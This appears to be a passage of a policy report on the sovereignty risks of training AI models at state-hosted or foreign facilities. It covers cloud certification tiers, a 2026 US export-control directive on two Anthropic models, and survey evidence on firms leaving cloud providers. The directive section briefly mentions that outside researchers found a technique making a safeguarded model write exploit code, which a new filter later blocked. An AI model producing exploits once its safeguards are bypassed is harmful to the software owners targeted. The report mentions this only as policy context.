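Some tenants may not get the protection against foreign governments. Anchor customers can run their share of a gigafactory outside the sovereignty conditions, though the screening of users still applies to them. If an American cloud company were an anchor customer, a start-up that rented chips from it could therefore go through the screening without getting the protection.

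### SecNumCloud and the proposed European tiers

France already certifies cloud services that foreign governments can't easily reach. Since 2022, the SecNumCloud security standard from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, has required certified providers to keep their headquarters in the EU. Non-European shareholders can't hold more than 24 per cent of a provider individually or 39 per cent together. Providers must store and process customers' data in the EU, and their foreign suppliers must not be able to obtain that data.

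A service can qualify even if it uses American technology. S3NS, which the French defence company Thales controls, obtained the certificate in December 2025 for a cloud built on Google's software. Google can't order S3NS to hand over a customer's files. But S3NS depends on Google for updates, so if the US government told Google to stop supplying them, the service would gradually become less secure.

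SecNumCloud doesn't restrict the French state, which wrote the standard and awards the certificates. A French judge can still order a certified provider to disclose a tenant's files. The certificate also protects an American-owned tenant less than a French one, because US prosecutors can order the tenant's parent company to hand over the files without going through the cloud provider.

The European Commission wants to extend this approach. Three non-European companies control more than 70 per cent of the EU's cloud market, and the Commission's proposed **Cloud and AI Development Act** would set four tiers of sovereignty for cloud services. The Commission published a similar scale in October 2025 for its own cloud purchases, which gives an idea of what such tiers can measure:

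| Level on the Commission's 2025 scale | What it means |
|---|---|
| **1** | EU law applies on paper, but a non-EU company controls the service. |
| **2** | EU law is enforceable, but the service still depends heavily on non-EU suppliers. |
| **3** | Non-EU companies have only marginal control. |
| **4** | EU companies control everything, with no critical foreign dependencies. |

American cloud companies and their trade associations object that ownership tests discriminate against them without improving security. They won this argument in 2024, when the drafters of an EU-wide cloud security certificate removed requirements modelled on SecNumCloud. The new Act is still a proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states can change.

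The industry has a point about hackers, since a large American cloud may well have better security engineers than a small European one. Its argument is weaker for government orders, because a provider's ownership helps determine which courts it has to obey. But a start-up that mainly fears its own government would gain nothing from even the highest tier.

### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards. It released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same new model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software against attacks. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

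The government learned of Amazon's report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with senior officials in a series of tense calls, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. The officials weren't persuaded and described export controls as a last resort.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department's letter required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

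The administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. The administration blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness", and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more powerful version. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique unlocked no abilities unique to Mythos, and that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit.

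The letter became public on 16 June. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that a particular export needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the department had regularly used such letters, which it doesn't publish, to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The department had never sent one this broad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

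The Commerce Department cited two provisions, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, covers exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, so it seems a poor fit for an order that also covered Canadians.

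It's also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When a user in Berlin sends Fable 5 a question, the answer crosses the Atlantic but the weights stay on a server. But US rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that the directive extends this from technical knowledge to the use of a model. The Harvard essay says the question is unsettled. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

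On 26 June the department let approved US organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

Anthropic had also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable future models and significant computing power for government testing and research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Some of these continued work Anthropic was already doing, so it's hard to tell how much the government gained from the ban. But a foreign company might expect a similar negotiation if it wanted a ban on its own model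 lifted.

### When weights can't leave

Anthropic still had American employees who could work on its models, but a foreign tenant might not have any. Suppose the Dutch company trains its next model at a facility in Tennessee, and all its engineers are Dutch citizens. If the Commerce Department sent a similar letter about that model, the engineers couldn't log in, and they couldn't copy the weights to Rotterdam without a licence. The company would still own the model, but its contract with the facility couldn't override the licence requirement, even if the facility's managers wanted to help.

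The legal doubts about the June directive would help this company less than they help Anthropic's customers, because those doubts concern people who use a model remotely while its weights don't move. Copying the weights from Tennessee to Rotterdam sends the technology itself abroad, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of an export.

The company gets little warning from published rules. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden administration rule that would have required licences to export the weights of some of the most powerful models. Most developers have therefore had no reason to expect a licence requirement. But the June letter took effect on the day it arrived, and Mayer Brown warns that treating models as controlled technology could affect far more than one or two developers.

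The letter would have the same force at a commercial data centre in Virginia, so most of this risk comes from training in the United States. A state facility adds a little risk because its staff could lock the engineers' accounts themselves. If the company had also accepted Genesis money, the two-year rule could stop its parent from receiving the results, even if nobody thought the model was dangerous.

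The US government is known to have done this once so far, for 18 days, to one of the most capable models in the world. A company that predicts corrosion in bridges is unlikely to receive such a letter. Firms whose models find software flaws or design biological agents should take the risk more seriously, and so should a firm that couldn't survive a few weeks without its product.

The precaution against a sudden loss of access would also help here. The company could copy each saved version of the model home during training, while no licence is necessary. This wouldn't fully solve the problem, because US export rules can also restrict what a company does abroad with technology that came from the United States. Officials would struggle to enforce those restrictions against a Dutch company with no American business, but would find it much easier if the company had a US subsidiary or rented from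 an American cloud.

A hardened site, with no outside network connections, would make this precaution much harder, because a foreign tenant would need the host's permission each time it wanted to take a copy of the model home. The security measures that keep Chinese spies out would also give the host state complete control over whether the model left. Even if the contract guaranteed a schedule for removing copies, a licence requirement could interrupt it.

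European governments have a similar power. EU export rules let a member state require a licence, for public security reasons, for technology that isn't on the EU's control list, and sending a file abroad counts as an export. An American-owned start-up in a French facility could be in the same position as the Dutch company.

### One model, several governments

A foreign-owned tenant may receive orders from two or three governments and be unable to obey them all.

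Suppose a rival sues the Dutch parent in The Hague for stealing the rival's training data, and the court orders the parent to produce the weights that its Delaware subsidiary fine-tuned in the Genesis project. The two-year clause forbids the subsidiary to send them without DOE's approval. If DOE refuses or takes too long, the parent may face a penalty in the Netherlands, but the subsidiary would break a contract with the US government by sending the weights. The parent could offer to let an expert inspect them in the United States, but the Dutch court wouldn't have to accept that.

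The company can change which governments are involved by training somewhere else:

| Where the Dutch company trains | Who could obtain the weights | Who could stop them leaving |
|---|---|---|
| **US national laboratory** | The United States, under the login notice or with a warrant. The Netherlands, by an order to the company. | The United States |
| **Finnish gigafactory with an EU-controlled operator** | Finland, by an order to the operator. The Netherlands, by an order to the company or the operator. | Finland, mainly if the weights were leaving the EU |
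| **American cloud company's data centre in the Netherlands** | The Netherlands. The United States, under the CLOUD Act. | The Netherlands. The United States could also press the provider to suspend the account. |

The Finnish site gives the Dutch company the best protection against the United States. An American-owned company would gain much less there, because US officials could approach its parent company in California directly. Moving to Finland would give the company a second government to deal with and would hardly reduce the US government's power over it.

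A Dutch start-up that already rents chips in Virginia is subject to American warrants and export controls. If it moved to an American national laboratory, the main changes would be that staff would have the right to open its files and, if it took project money, that DOE's two-year rule would apply. A start-up that moved there from a Dutch provider would become subject to all of these conditions at once.

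## Have customers left cloud providers over government access?

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents about the agency's surveillance. Some described PRISM, a programme that collected foreigners' communications from American companies such as Microsoft, Google and Yahoo. A German or Brazilian firm that kept its files with an American cloud provider now had a well-publicised reason to move them. This was the nearest thing to a large test of how many firms would turn down a service because a government might read their files. Many firms told pollsters that they might move their files, but far fewer seem to have done it.

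### The forecasts of 2013

Two months later, Castro (2013), in *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, forecast that American cloud companies would lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion by 2016. Castro, an analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, started from market forecasts that put cloud spending outside the United States at $113.9 billion in 2016. American companies' share of that spending was likely to shrink anyway as foreign rivals grew. Castro assumed that the disclosures would make it shrink faster:

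| American share of cloud spending outside the US | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the disclosures** | 85% | 80% | 75% |
| **Low estimate of the damage** | 80% | 73% | 65% |
| **High estimate of the damage** | 80% | 70% | 55% |

Most of the loss comes in the last year. In the high estimate, American companies lose 20 percentage points of market share in 2016, or $22.8 billion of a $113.9 billion market. Castro was forecasting slower growth rather than an exodus, because the market was growing so fast that their foreign revenue would still have risen slightly, from $60.7 billion in 2014 to $62.6 billion in 2016.

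The assumed losses rest mainly on *Government Access to Information* (2013), a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Of the respondents from outside the United States, 56 per cent said they were less likely to use an American cloud provider, and 10 per cent said they had already cancelled a project with one. A trade-press report, *Overseas Companies Reluctant To Use U.S. Cloud After Snowden NSA Leaks*, gives the number of non-American respondents as 207, so about 21 people reported a cancellation. According to *US tech firms losing business over PRISM* (2013), the association ran the survey online from 25 June to 9 July, weeks after the first stories about the Snowden leaks.

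Those people also chose to answer an open invitation from the Cloud Security Alliance, and people angry about surveillance were probably more likely to respond. Even if they were typical, cancelling one project doesn't mean a company moved a tenth of its spending.

A reply from the market research firm Forrester, *The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, put the possible loss much higher, at $180 billion, or about a quarter of the IT services market. At least $100 billion of that would have fallen on providers outside the United States, on the theory that customers would realise other governments spy too and stop outsourcing to anyone. But the article called this outcome "probably unrealistic", because most companies valued the cloud more than they feared surveillance.

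### What customers said they did

Forrester later asked 1,668 technology managers outside the United States whether their company had "explicitly halted or reduced" spending on American internet services in the past year because of security concerns. According to SiliconANGLE's *NSA spying caused 9 percent of foreign firms to dump U.S. clouds* (2015), 26 per cent said yes. Of those, 34 per cent gave fear of spying by intelligence agencies as a reason, or about 9 per cent of the whole sample.

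Forrester's 9 per cent is probably the best single survey figure, because the survey asked a large sample about past behaviour. But not all of the 9 per cent had left American clouds, because the question also covered companies that only reduced their spending, and it included outsourcing as well as cloud services.

More important for AI developers, 53 per cent of respondents in the same survey said they wouldn't trust any of their critical data to an American cloud company. On average, respondents kept only about a third of their company's data in American clouds. Many firms may have kept their most sensitive files out of American clouds all along, in which case they had nothing to withdraw in 2013 and a count of departures would miss them.

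In *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates*, Ferrara (2015) used Forrester's survey results to estimate that American companies would lose just over $500 million in cloud revenue between 2014 and 2016, about a fortieth of Castro's low estimate. More customers had taken over their own security and encryption than had left. Ferrara put all lost foreign business at $47 billion, with most of the loss falling on traditional outsourcing companies, which run clients' computer systems. Both estimates rely on what managers said about their budgets, not on measured sales.

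In contrast, ITIF's *Beyond the USA Freedom Act* (2015), published two weeks before Ferrara's presentation, said that the damage to the US technology industry would probably far exceed $35 billion. It supported this with a list of cases instead of a new calculation, and some of the cases are weak. A large German insurer did drop a plan to manage its customer database with Salesforce, an American cloud company. But ITIF also cites Salesforce's $124 million loss in the quarter after the disclosures, when the company's revenue was growing by more than a third a year. A likelier cause of the loss is Salesforce's purchase of another company for about $2.5 billion shortly before.

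The most dramatic numbers came from hosting companies that stood to gain if customers left American hosts. PEER, based in Vancouver, surveyed 300 British and Canadian businesses and reported that 25 per cent were ending contracts with American hosts, according to The Daily Dot. Artmotion, a Swiss company that Castro mentions, said its revenue rose 45 per cent in the month after the first stories, though a few new customers may have been enough to produce that increase.

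Two polls by Lieberman Software, which sold security products, show how unreliable such surveys can be. In November 2012, before the Snowden leaks, 48 per cent of respondents said that fear of government snooping discouraged them from using the cloud. In March 2014, after the leaks, only a third said they kept corporate data out of the cloud for that reason, as Capacity Media's *Telecoms in the post-Snowden era* reports. The leaks are unlikely to have reduced fear of surveillance. The two polls asked different questions, probably of different people.

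### What happened to the money

American cloud companies kept growing. Amazon's cloud revenue rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016, although those figures include sales to American customers.

Figures for Europe alone are more useful. Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025) reports that European companies' share of their own cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and then stopped falling. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had 70 per cent in 2025. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold, which implies that they won only about an eighth of the new spending.

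New spending is a better guide to preferences than old contracts, because a company starting a project can choose a provider without moving anything. But companies often start new projects with the provider they already have, so new spending is still an imperfect guide.

Researchers have also measured which providers organisations use, rather than asking managers. *Heads in the Clouds* (2021) counted universities with at least one system at a major public cloud provider. Between January 2015 and June 2021, the number rose from 2 to 41 in Germany (about half of the German universities sampled) and from 10 to 25 in France (about a third). Universities in Germany, France and Austria used these clouds less than those in Britain and the Netherlands, which may reflect stronger worries about privacy, but use rose in all five countries. *Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (2021) found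 that the share of Swedish web domains hosted by American companies rose from 12 to 22 per cent between 2017 and 2021.

None of this proves that the disclosures had no effect, because American companies might have grown even faster without them. To test this, a researcher would have to compare customers who had reason to fear the NSA with similar customers who didn't. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for cloud services. Economists have used a similar method to study the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, by comparing European and American firms in a cloud company's records before and after the law.

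The closest academic work looks at investors rather than customers. In *NSA Revelations of Privacy Breaches*, Sinanaj, Cziesla and colleagues (2015) studied 27 news reports from June 2013 to March 2014 that tied a listed company to NSA surveillance. They compared each company's share price movements around the day of the news with how the shares normally moved with the stock market, estimated from the previous 150 trading days. Over the day before and the day of the news, the shares fell about 0.5 per cent more than expected. They began to recover the next day.

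The drop is small enough that chance could explain it. The 27 reports fall on only 12 dates, so many of the companies were in the news on the same day. The study also had no control group of unaffected competitors, and its sample includes hard-drive makers and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, which was a target of the spying. At most, the result suggests that investors didn't expect a rush of customers to leave.

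Individuals changed their habits more than companies did. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016) reports that traffic to Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive topics fell by nearly 30 per cent after the disclosures. But leaving a cloud provider is harder than skipping an article, because a company may have to rebuild its systems.

### The German trustee cloud

Microsoft let worried customers buy protection from the US government while still using its software. In November 2015 Microsoft (2015) announced two German data centres, in Magdeburg and Frankfurt, where Deutsche Telekom would control all access to customers' data. The service, aimed at customers in highly regulated industries, opened in September 2016.

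The protection was partly contractual. Besides their contract with Microsoft, customers signed an amendment that made T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, their data trustee. According to Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft could then access customers' data only if T-Systems or the customer allowed it. eWeek's *Microsoft Bringing Cloud Services to Germany Using Data Trustee Model* explains that T-Systems supervised Microsoft's staff under German law whenever it let them in, for example to fix a fault. The data centres were also separate from Microsoft's global network.

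If an American court ordered Microsoft to hand over a customer's files from the trustee cloud, Microsoft could answer that it didn't control them. That answer became more useful in March 2018, when Congress passed the CLOUD Act. If fear of US access had been driving German demand, the trustee cloud should have done well from then on.

Instead, Microsoft announced in the same month that it would open ordinary data centres in Germany, connected to its global network and without a trustee. That August it stopped accepting new customers for the trustee cloud, and it closed the service on 29 October 2021.

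Microsoft explained that customers' needs had shifted and that the isolation of the trustee cloud limited the flexibility they wanted. That isolation, which kept Microsoft's American staff out, also made it harder to offer the same features as elsewhere. The trustee version of Office 365 never got Teams, the workplace chat program Microsoft launched in 2017. After August 2018, Microsoft told customers in *Welcome to Azure Germany* to expect no new services.

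The trustee also seems to have made the service expensive. Microsoft advertised "market competitive pricing" as an advantage of the new data centres, which suggests that the old ones lacked it. Nextcloud's *High prices and issues with stability, performance and security* suggests that these problems led Microsoft to drop the service. Nextcloud sells a rival product, so it stood to benefit from the failure.

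Large German companies were willing to use the replacement, which had no trustee. Microsoft named Deutsche Bank and SAP among the companies that would work with it there. Deutsche Telekom, which had supplied the trustee for the earlier version, agreed to help bring customers to the new one.

The closure shows that too few customers would accept a higher price and fewer features in return for a trustee, but not how many would have chosen one if the service had otherwise been the same. Microsoft's explanation gives no customer numbers. A bank that greatly feared the US government might still have turned the service down because it needed Teams.

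The trustee cloud also wasn't a test of whether customers fear a state host. The German government owned nearly a third of Deutsche Telekom, directly and through a state bank, and Castro had pointed out in 2013 that German intelligence could monitor telecommunications without a court order. A German company that chose the trustee was avoiding the American government by relying on a business partly owned by its own government.

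### Europe in 2026

The political reasons to leave American providers have grown stronger since then. Participants in DFRLab's workshops in May and June 2026 said US demands for Greenland had caused a "material shift" in how European governments saw the United States. European participants feared that the US government could exploit their dependence on American technology, either by using US law to access their data or by having providers cut off service. Some participants thought a cut-off was unlikely to do lasting damage, because the SWIFT payment network had cut off individual countries without bringing down global finance, but others thought this view was complacent.

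American companies' market share has so far risen. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 61 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2023 and 63 per cent two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends*. By the second quarter of 2026 they had 67 per cent, according to *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026).

But world figures could easily hide a European shift away from American suppliers. *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026), an article in a German data-storage magazine, objects that these suppliers' record sales are weak evidence about Europe, because most AI investment is in the United States and few suppliers publish European figures. The numbers support this objection. Europe spent about $70 billion on cloud services in 2024. If customers had moved a tenth of that away from American companies, the shift would be about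 $1.75 billion a quarter, or little more than 1 per cent of the $143 billion the world spent in the second quarter of 2026. World spending then rose by $25 billion in the third quarter, to $168 billion (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

Some organisations really have left, or tried to:

- **BAE Systems** abandoned a plan to use Microsoft's online office software in 2011 because of the Patriot Act, a US surveillance law. This was two years before Snowden.
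- **The German government** said in 2014 that it would end a network contract with the American company Verizon, citing the NSA disclosures.
- **The state of Schleswig-Holstein** finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source software in 2025. It wanted independence from foreign suppliers, but it also expected to save millions of euros in licence fees.
- **The International Criminal Court** decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software after the United States imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, who reportedly lost access to his email. Microsoft denies that it cut off services to the court.
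- **Airbus** said in late 2025 that it would look for a European cloud for its most sensitive systems, including aircraft designs, but it wasn't sure that any European provider was big enough.

Most of these are public bodies or defence companies, which foreign intelligence agencies have an obvious reason to target. The court also feared losing its service more than having its files read. Public bodies have also been moving towards cloud providers. In RPTU's *Microsoft cloud data trap?*, Germany's computer science society warns that more and more government agencies want to join Microsoft's cloud.

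Sales of "sovereign" clouds, which promise protection from foreign governments, are a poor measure of how many customers have left their cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell such services, so a worried customer can buy one without changing provider. Yew, Creasey and colleagues argue in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) that this lets the sellers decide what sovereignty means. A rise in sales would show that customers care about the label, but some of these products would protect them from a US warrant much better than others.

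Customers who want to leave also have few alternatives. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total value and 56 per cent of the value of projects meant for AI. Companies from the host country operated 19 per cent of the AI value. The data are rough, since the researchers couldn't identify an operator for a quarter of the AI value. TelecomTV's *Europe's cloud players are minnows on their home turf* predicts that European providers will remain a niche.

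German companies' survey answers are consistent with this. A Deutsche Telekom sales paper quotes statements from a June 2025 survey by Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, including that Germany depends too much on American cloud providers and that the respondent's business would stop without cloud services. Deutsche Telekom sells a competing cloud, so it has an interest in the first statement. A manager could easily agree with both statements and keep renting from an American company while complaining about it.

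It is too early to tell whether the June 2026 directive that shut off two of Anthropic's models has changed this. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, treats the directive as proof that the United States has an AI "kill switch", and describes a series of measures by the EU and Britain in response. Governments can announce measures within weeks, but a large company that decided in July to leave its provider would probably still be planning the move.

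### From cloud customers to AI developers

Some differences between an AI start-up and the companies in these surveys would make the start-up more wary of government access, and others less. It has more to lose, because anyone who copies its model weights has its product, while a foreign agency that reads an insurer's email probably won't compete with the insurer. Weights are the kind of critical data that 53 per cent of Forrester's respondents wouldn't give to an American cloud. BAE and Airbus, which also depend on secret designs, were more cautious than the average customer.

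The most common response to Snowden's leaks was to encrypt files and keep the key. This is also less useful to a developer, because it protects saved copies of a model but not the model during training, when the chips have to work on unencrypted numbers.

However, most intelligence agencies would be more interested in a foreign ministry's email than in a model that predicts how batteries wear out. The start-up's model also loses value within a few years, while a company's correspondence with its lawyers can stay sensitive for decades.

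Some customers can also switch providers faster than others. A bank with hundreds of programs on Amazon's cloud might need years to move them. A twelve-person company with one training run can copy its code, data and latest weights to another provider in days, if it can find the chips. Because AI start-ups like this could leave sooner if they were frightened, a lack of departures among them would be better evidence of calm than a lack of departures among banks.

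The difficulty of switching providers has mostly helped American cloud companies, because they already had their customers when news of government access broke. A new state facility would start with no tenants and would have to persuade developers to leave a provider they know. Reluctance to switch would therefore put the government at a disadvantage, even if developers feared it no more than European companies feared the NSA.

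The German trustee cloud is the better comparison, since it also had to attract customers to something new. It offered more protection at a higher price and with fewer features, and it failed. A state facility on the Department of Energy's terms would offer less protection from its host, but perhaps cheaper chips. If customers care as much about price and features as the German case suggests, many start-ups would accept less protection for cheaper chips. They would also avoid a facility with long queues and outdated software, even if its contract protected them well, and officials could easily conclude that they stayed away out of fear of government access.

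## Have technology firms avoided public supercomputers and government contracts?

European firms that rent computing from Amazon worry that a government might order Amazon to hand over their files. Firms that sell to the Pentagon or run jobs on public supercomputers deal with the government directly, so their behaviour is more relevant evidence about state hosting. These firms object to the rights that governments claim in their technology, but they complain more often about paperwork and delay.

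### Why firms turn down defence work

For *Military Acquisitions* (2017), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 12 innovative companies that didn't typically sell to the Pentagon. GAO chose them by size, technology and how much business they did with the department. The report lists six things that deterred them, in no particular order: complex procedures, long contracting times, unstable budgets, unusual contract terms, inexperienced contracting staff, and concerns about intellectual property. One company had compared two proposals for similar products. The Pentagon proposal took 25 full-time employees a year and cost millions of dollars, while the commercial one took three part-time employees two months and cost thousands.

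Twelve interviews can show which complaints exist but not how common they are. According to Inside Defense, the 12 companies included some very large ones, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the data-analysis company Palantir, all of which have since become major Pentagon suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and Palantir signed an Army agreement in 2025 worth up to $10 billion. Whatever worried these companies in 2017, they accepted the department's terms or negotiated better ones once enough money was at stake. A start-up may not have the lawyers to negotiate better terms.

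Decker and Sheinbaum (2024), in *Shining a Light on the Defense Department's Industrial Base Problems*, surveyed a much larger group in late 2023 and received 859 responses. They asked firms which government rights to their intellectual property they would accept in a contract. The broadest were unlimited rights, which NERSC's free user agreement also requires. Government-purpose rights let the government share a technology with other contractors, but only for government work. Restricted rights let it do little more than run the software itself.

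About two-thirds of respondents would accept government-purpose rights, and 27 per cent would accept unlimited rights. Among firms with venture capital, only 15 per cent would accept unlimited rights. Venture-backed firms made up about a quarter of the sample (some 200 companies) and are the respondents most like AI start-ups. If most AI start-ups feel the same way, they might refuse NERSC's free agreement. That would be an objection to a contract term, which is different from a fear that an administrator will copy their weights.

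The answers may not reflect what firms would do if offered a contract. From the written comments, Decker and Sheinbaum concluded that most companies were very protective of their intellectual property but didn't understand the government's categories. One respondent described a choice between paying heavily for legal advice and taking the risk.

The survey also asked firms which kind of access was hardest to get. Classified environments came first, at 44 per cent, against 18 per cent for licences and certifications. A small company needs a security clearance to bid for classified work, but often can't get one until a classified customer asks for it. It also needs a secure room, which only large contractors own. These firms were complaining about being kept out of secure facilities, not about having to use them. Decker and Sheinbaum recommend that the government set up shared secure sites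 for such companies, which would be similar to a hardened facility for training models.

Firms that stopped selling to the Pentagon rarely mention intellectual property as a reason. *The "Shrinking" Defense Industrial Base* (Hyatt and Everhart, 2024) started with a list of about 45,000 companies that seemed to have left, of which 679 confirmed that they had and explained why. About a quarter of those 679 had stopped bidding because of something they disliked about working with the department. Together with a few companies that were still bidding despite a problem, they gave 286 specific reasons, including bureaucracy (81) and the bidding process (74). Only one company chose intellectual property, which was on the list of possible answers.

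The one-in-286 result comes from a survey in which only about 1 per cent of the emails produced a response, and few of the companies resembled AI developers. Only 72 of the 679 companies did research and development under their last contract, and a caterer or a parts wholesaler has few technical secrets to lose. All 679 had accepted at least one Pentagon contract, so the survey excluded firms that had refused to sign any. The journal version of the study, in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* (2025), suggests that intellectual property may matter more to firms that stay or are considering entry, and a new state facility would have to attract firms considering entry.

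Demands for intellectual property can still deter firms from some government contracts. GAO (2025) examined the engineering drawings and technical manuals that the Pentagon needs to maintain its weapons, and warned that contractors may refuse to bid if the department asks for more rights than it needs. DOE could deter tenants in the same way if it demanded rights in their models that it doesn't need to run a computing centre.

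The complaints have changed little since 2017. In March 2026, MITRE's *2026 State of Warfighting Acquisition Survey* (2026) asked 1,235 people what makes it hard for newcomers to sell to the Pentagon. Inflexible or complex procedures came first, at 54 per cent, down from 57 per cent a year earlier. Contracts that pay a company's costs plus a fee, which require detailed accounting, came next, along with unreliable supply chains. Intellectual property wasn't in the top three in either year. But only half the respondents worked for private companies, and many of the others were military officers or officials. The respondents were also describing newcomers' problems in general, not their own firms' decisions.

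Start-ups' interest in government work has grown, though. Defense Daily's *Federal Spending On Venture And Private Equity-Backed Companies Increased In FY '25* (2026) reports that federal spending commitments to national security companies backed by venture capital or private equity rose 22 per cent to $4.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Large AI developers have changed course too. After employees protested, Google decided in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and OpenAI banned military uses of its models until January 2024. By mid-2025 both had signed agreements like Anthropic's, worth up to $200 million each. Their earlier refusals had more to do with the ethics of military work than with fear of exposing their secrets.

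### Industry on public supercomputers

Defence contractors mostly deliver a product, whereas users of a public supercomputer bring their work to the government's machine. The natural measure of firms' willingness to do this would be the share of machine time they use and how much of that time goes to proprietary work. Comparable figures for the United States, the EU and Britain do not appear to exist.

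EU law caps paid commercial use at 20 per cent of the EU's share of each EuroHPC machine, and Livermore also limits proprietary work, so a low share of commercial use wouldn't prove that firms were afraid. The amount of proprietary work would be better evidence of firms' trust than total commercial use. A car maker might run crash simulations for a published study on a public machine but design its next model on its own computers. Officials would count it as a satisfied industrial user, even though it hadn't trusted them with its valuable work.

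Many large companies do keep such work in-house. A draft paper from ETP4HPC, a European industry group for supercomputing, says that industrial users often ran their own systems and that few public machines met their specific needs. Among other things, these users want EuroHPC's newer machines to protect confidential data. The Italian oil company Eni owns one of the fastest supercomputers in Europe, which it uses partly to search for oil and gas. A company that keeps a machine busy all year can usually save money by owning it, so Eni's choice doesn't necessarily mean that it fears the Italian government.

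EXCELLERAT is an EU-funded centre that helps engineering firms use supercomputers. Its *HPC for Industry* also lists data security risks among the things that keep smaller companies away, along with tight budgets, limited access and not knowing how to apply. But "data security" could refer to hackers or other users of the machine rather than government access, and the list doesn't show how many firms each problem affects.

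The British evidence is similarly vague. Umar (2026) argues in *Enhancing HPC Adoption Through User-Centred Design* that Britain's problem is "access with trust, usability, and real-world workflows", rather than access to computing as such. The argument is based on 67 survey responses and two workshops of about 20 people each, one of them on health research. Health researchers who worry about trust may be thinking of whether they can lawfully put patients' records on a shared machine, rather than whether the host might copy a model.

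Practical obstacles are much easier to document. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the older routes onto its supercomputers, which it designed mainly for science. The Regular track, for large projects, has two cut-off dates a year, and peer review takes four months. If the dates are six months apart, a firm that just misses one could wait ten months for a decision. For the largest projects, review alone takes six months. The newer AI tracks are far quicker, but the quickest offer only small allocations.

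Unfamiliar technology also deters firms. Most AI developers write their software for Nvidia's chips, but LUMI in Finland and Frontier at Oak Ridge use AMD's. Supercomputer users usually submit jobs to a shared queue and have less freedom to install software than they would on a rented cloud server. A small company might spend weeks adapting its code for an allocation that lasts three months.

Shorter queues or help from an engineer should win over a firm that avoids these machines only because they're inconvenient. They wouldn't reassure a firm that fears for its secrets, although that firm might still use the machine for work it plans to publish. A facility could therefore get some evidence of which concern keeps firms away by improving its service and checking whether the new users bring proprietary models or only open ones.

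### Start-ups in the AI Factories

The EU created its AI Factories partly to remove the practical obstacles, so start-ups' use of them should eventually be good evidence of whether fear of government access deters developers. EuroHPC JU has selected 19 factories and 13 "antennas", smaller national sites that link local users to a factory. The programme will add 15 supercomputers designed for AI and upgrade another.

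It's too early to judge take-up, because EuroHPC JU expected the sites to begin work gradually during 2026. Its March presentation gives the number of machines and the €2.6 billion that the programme has raised, but not the number of start-ups using the machines. Even a reliable count of those users would have to be compared with the number of eligible start-ups that were looking for computing.

Some start-ups have accepted public computing. According to LUMI, four language-technology companies, including Unbabel in Portugal, Tilde in Latvia and Textgain in Belgium, won a 2024 competition for €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on the LUMI and Leonardo supercomputers. An equal share of the computing time would run about 230 GPUs for a year. A separate programme, FFplus, selected 18 projects to help small companies develop generative AI on large public machines, with up to €300,000 for each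 project. CESGA's *The first FFplus open call for innovation studies was successful* reports that the participants came from 14 countries.

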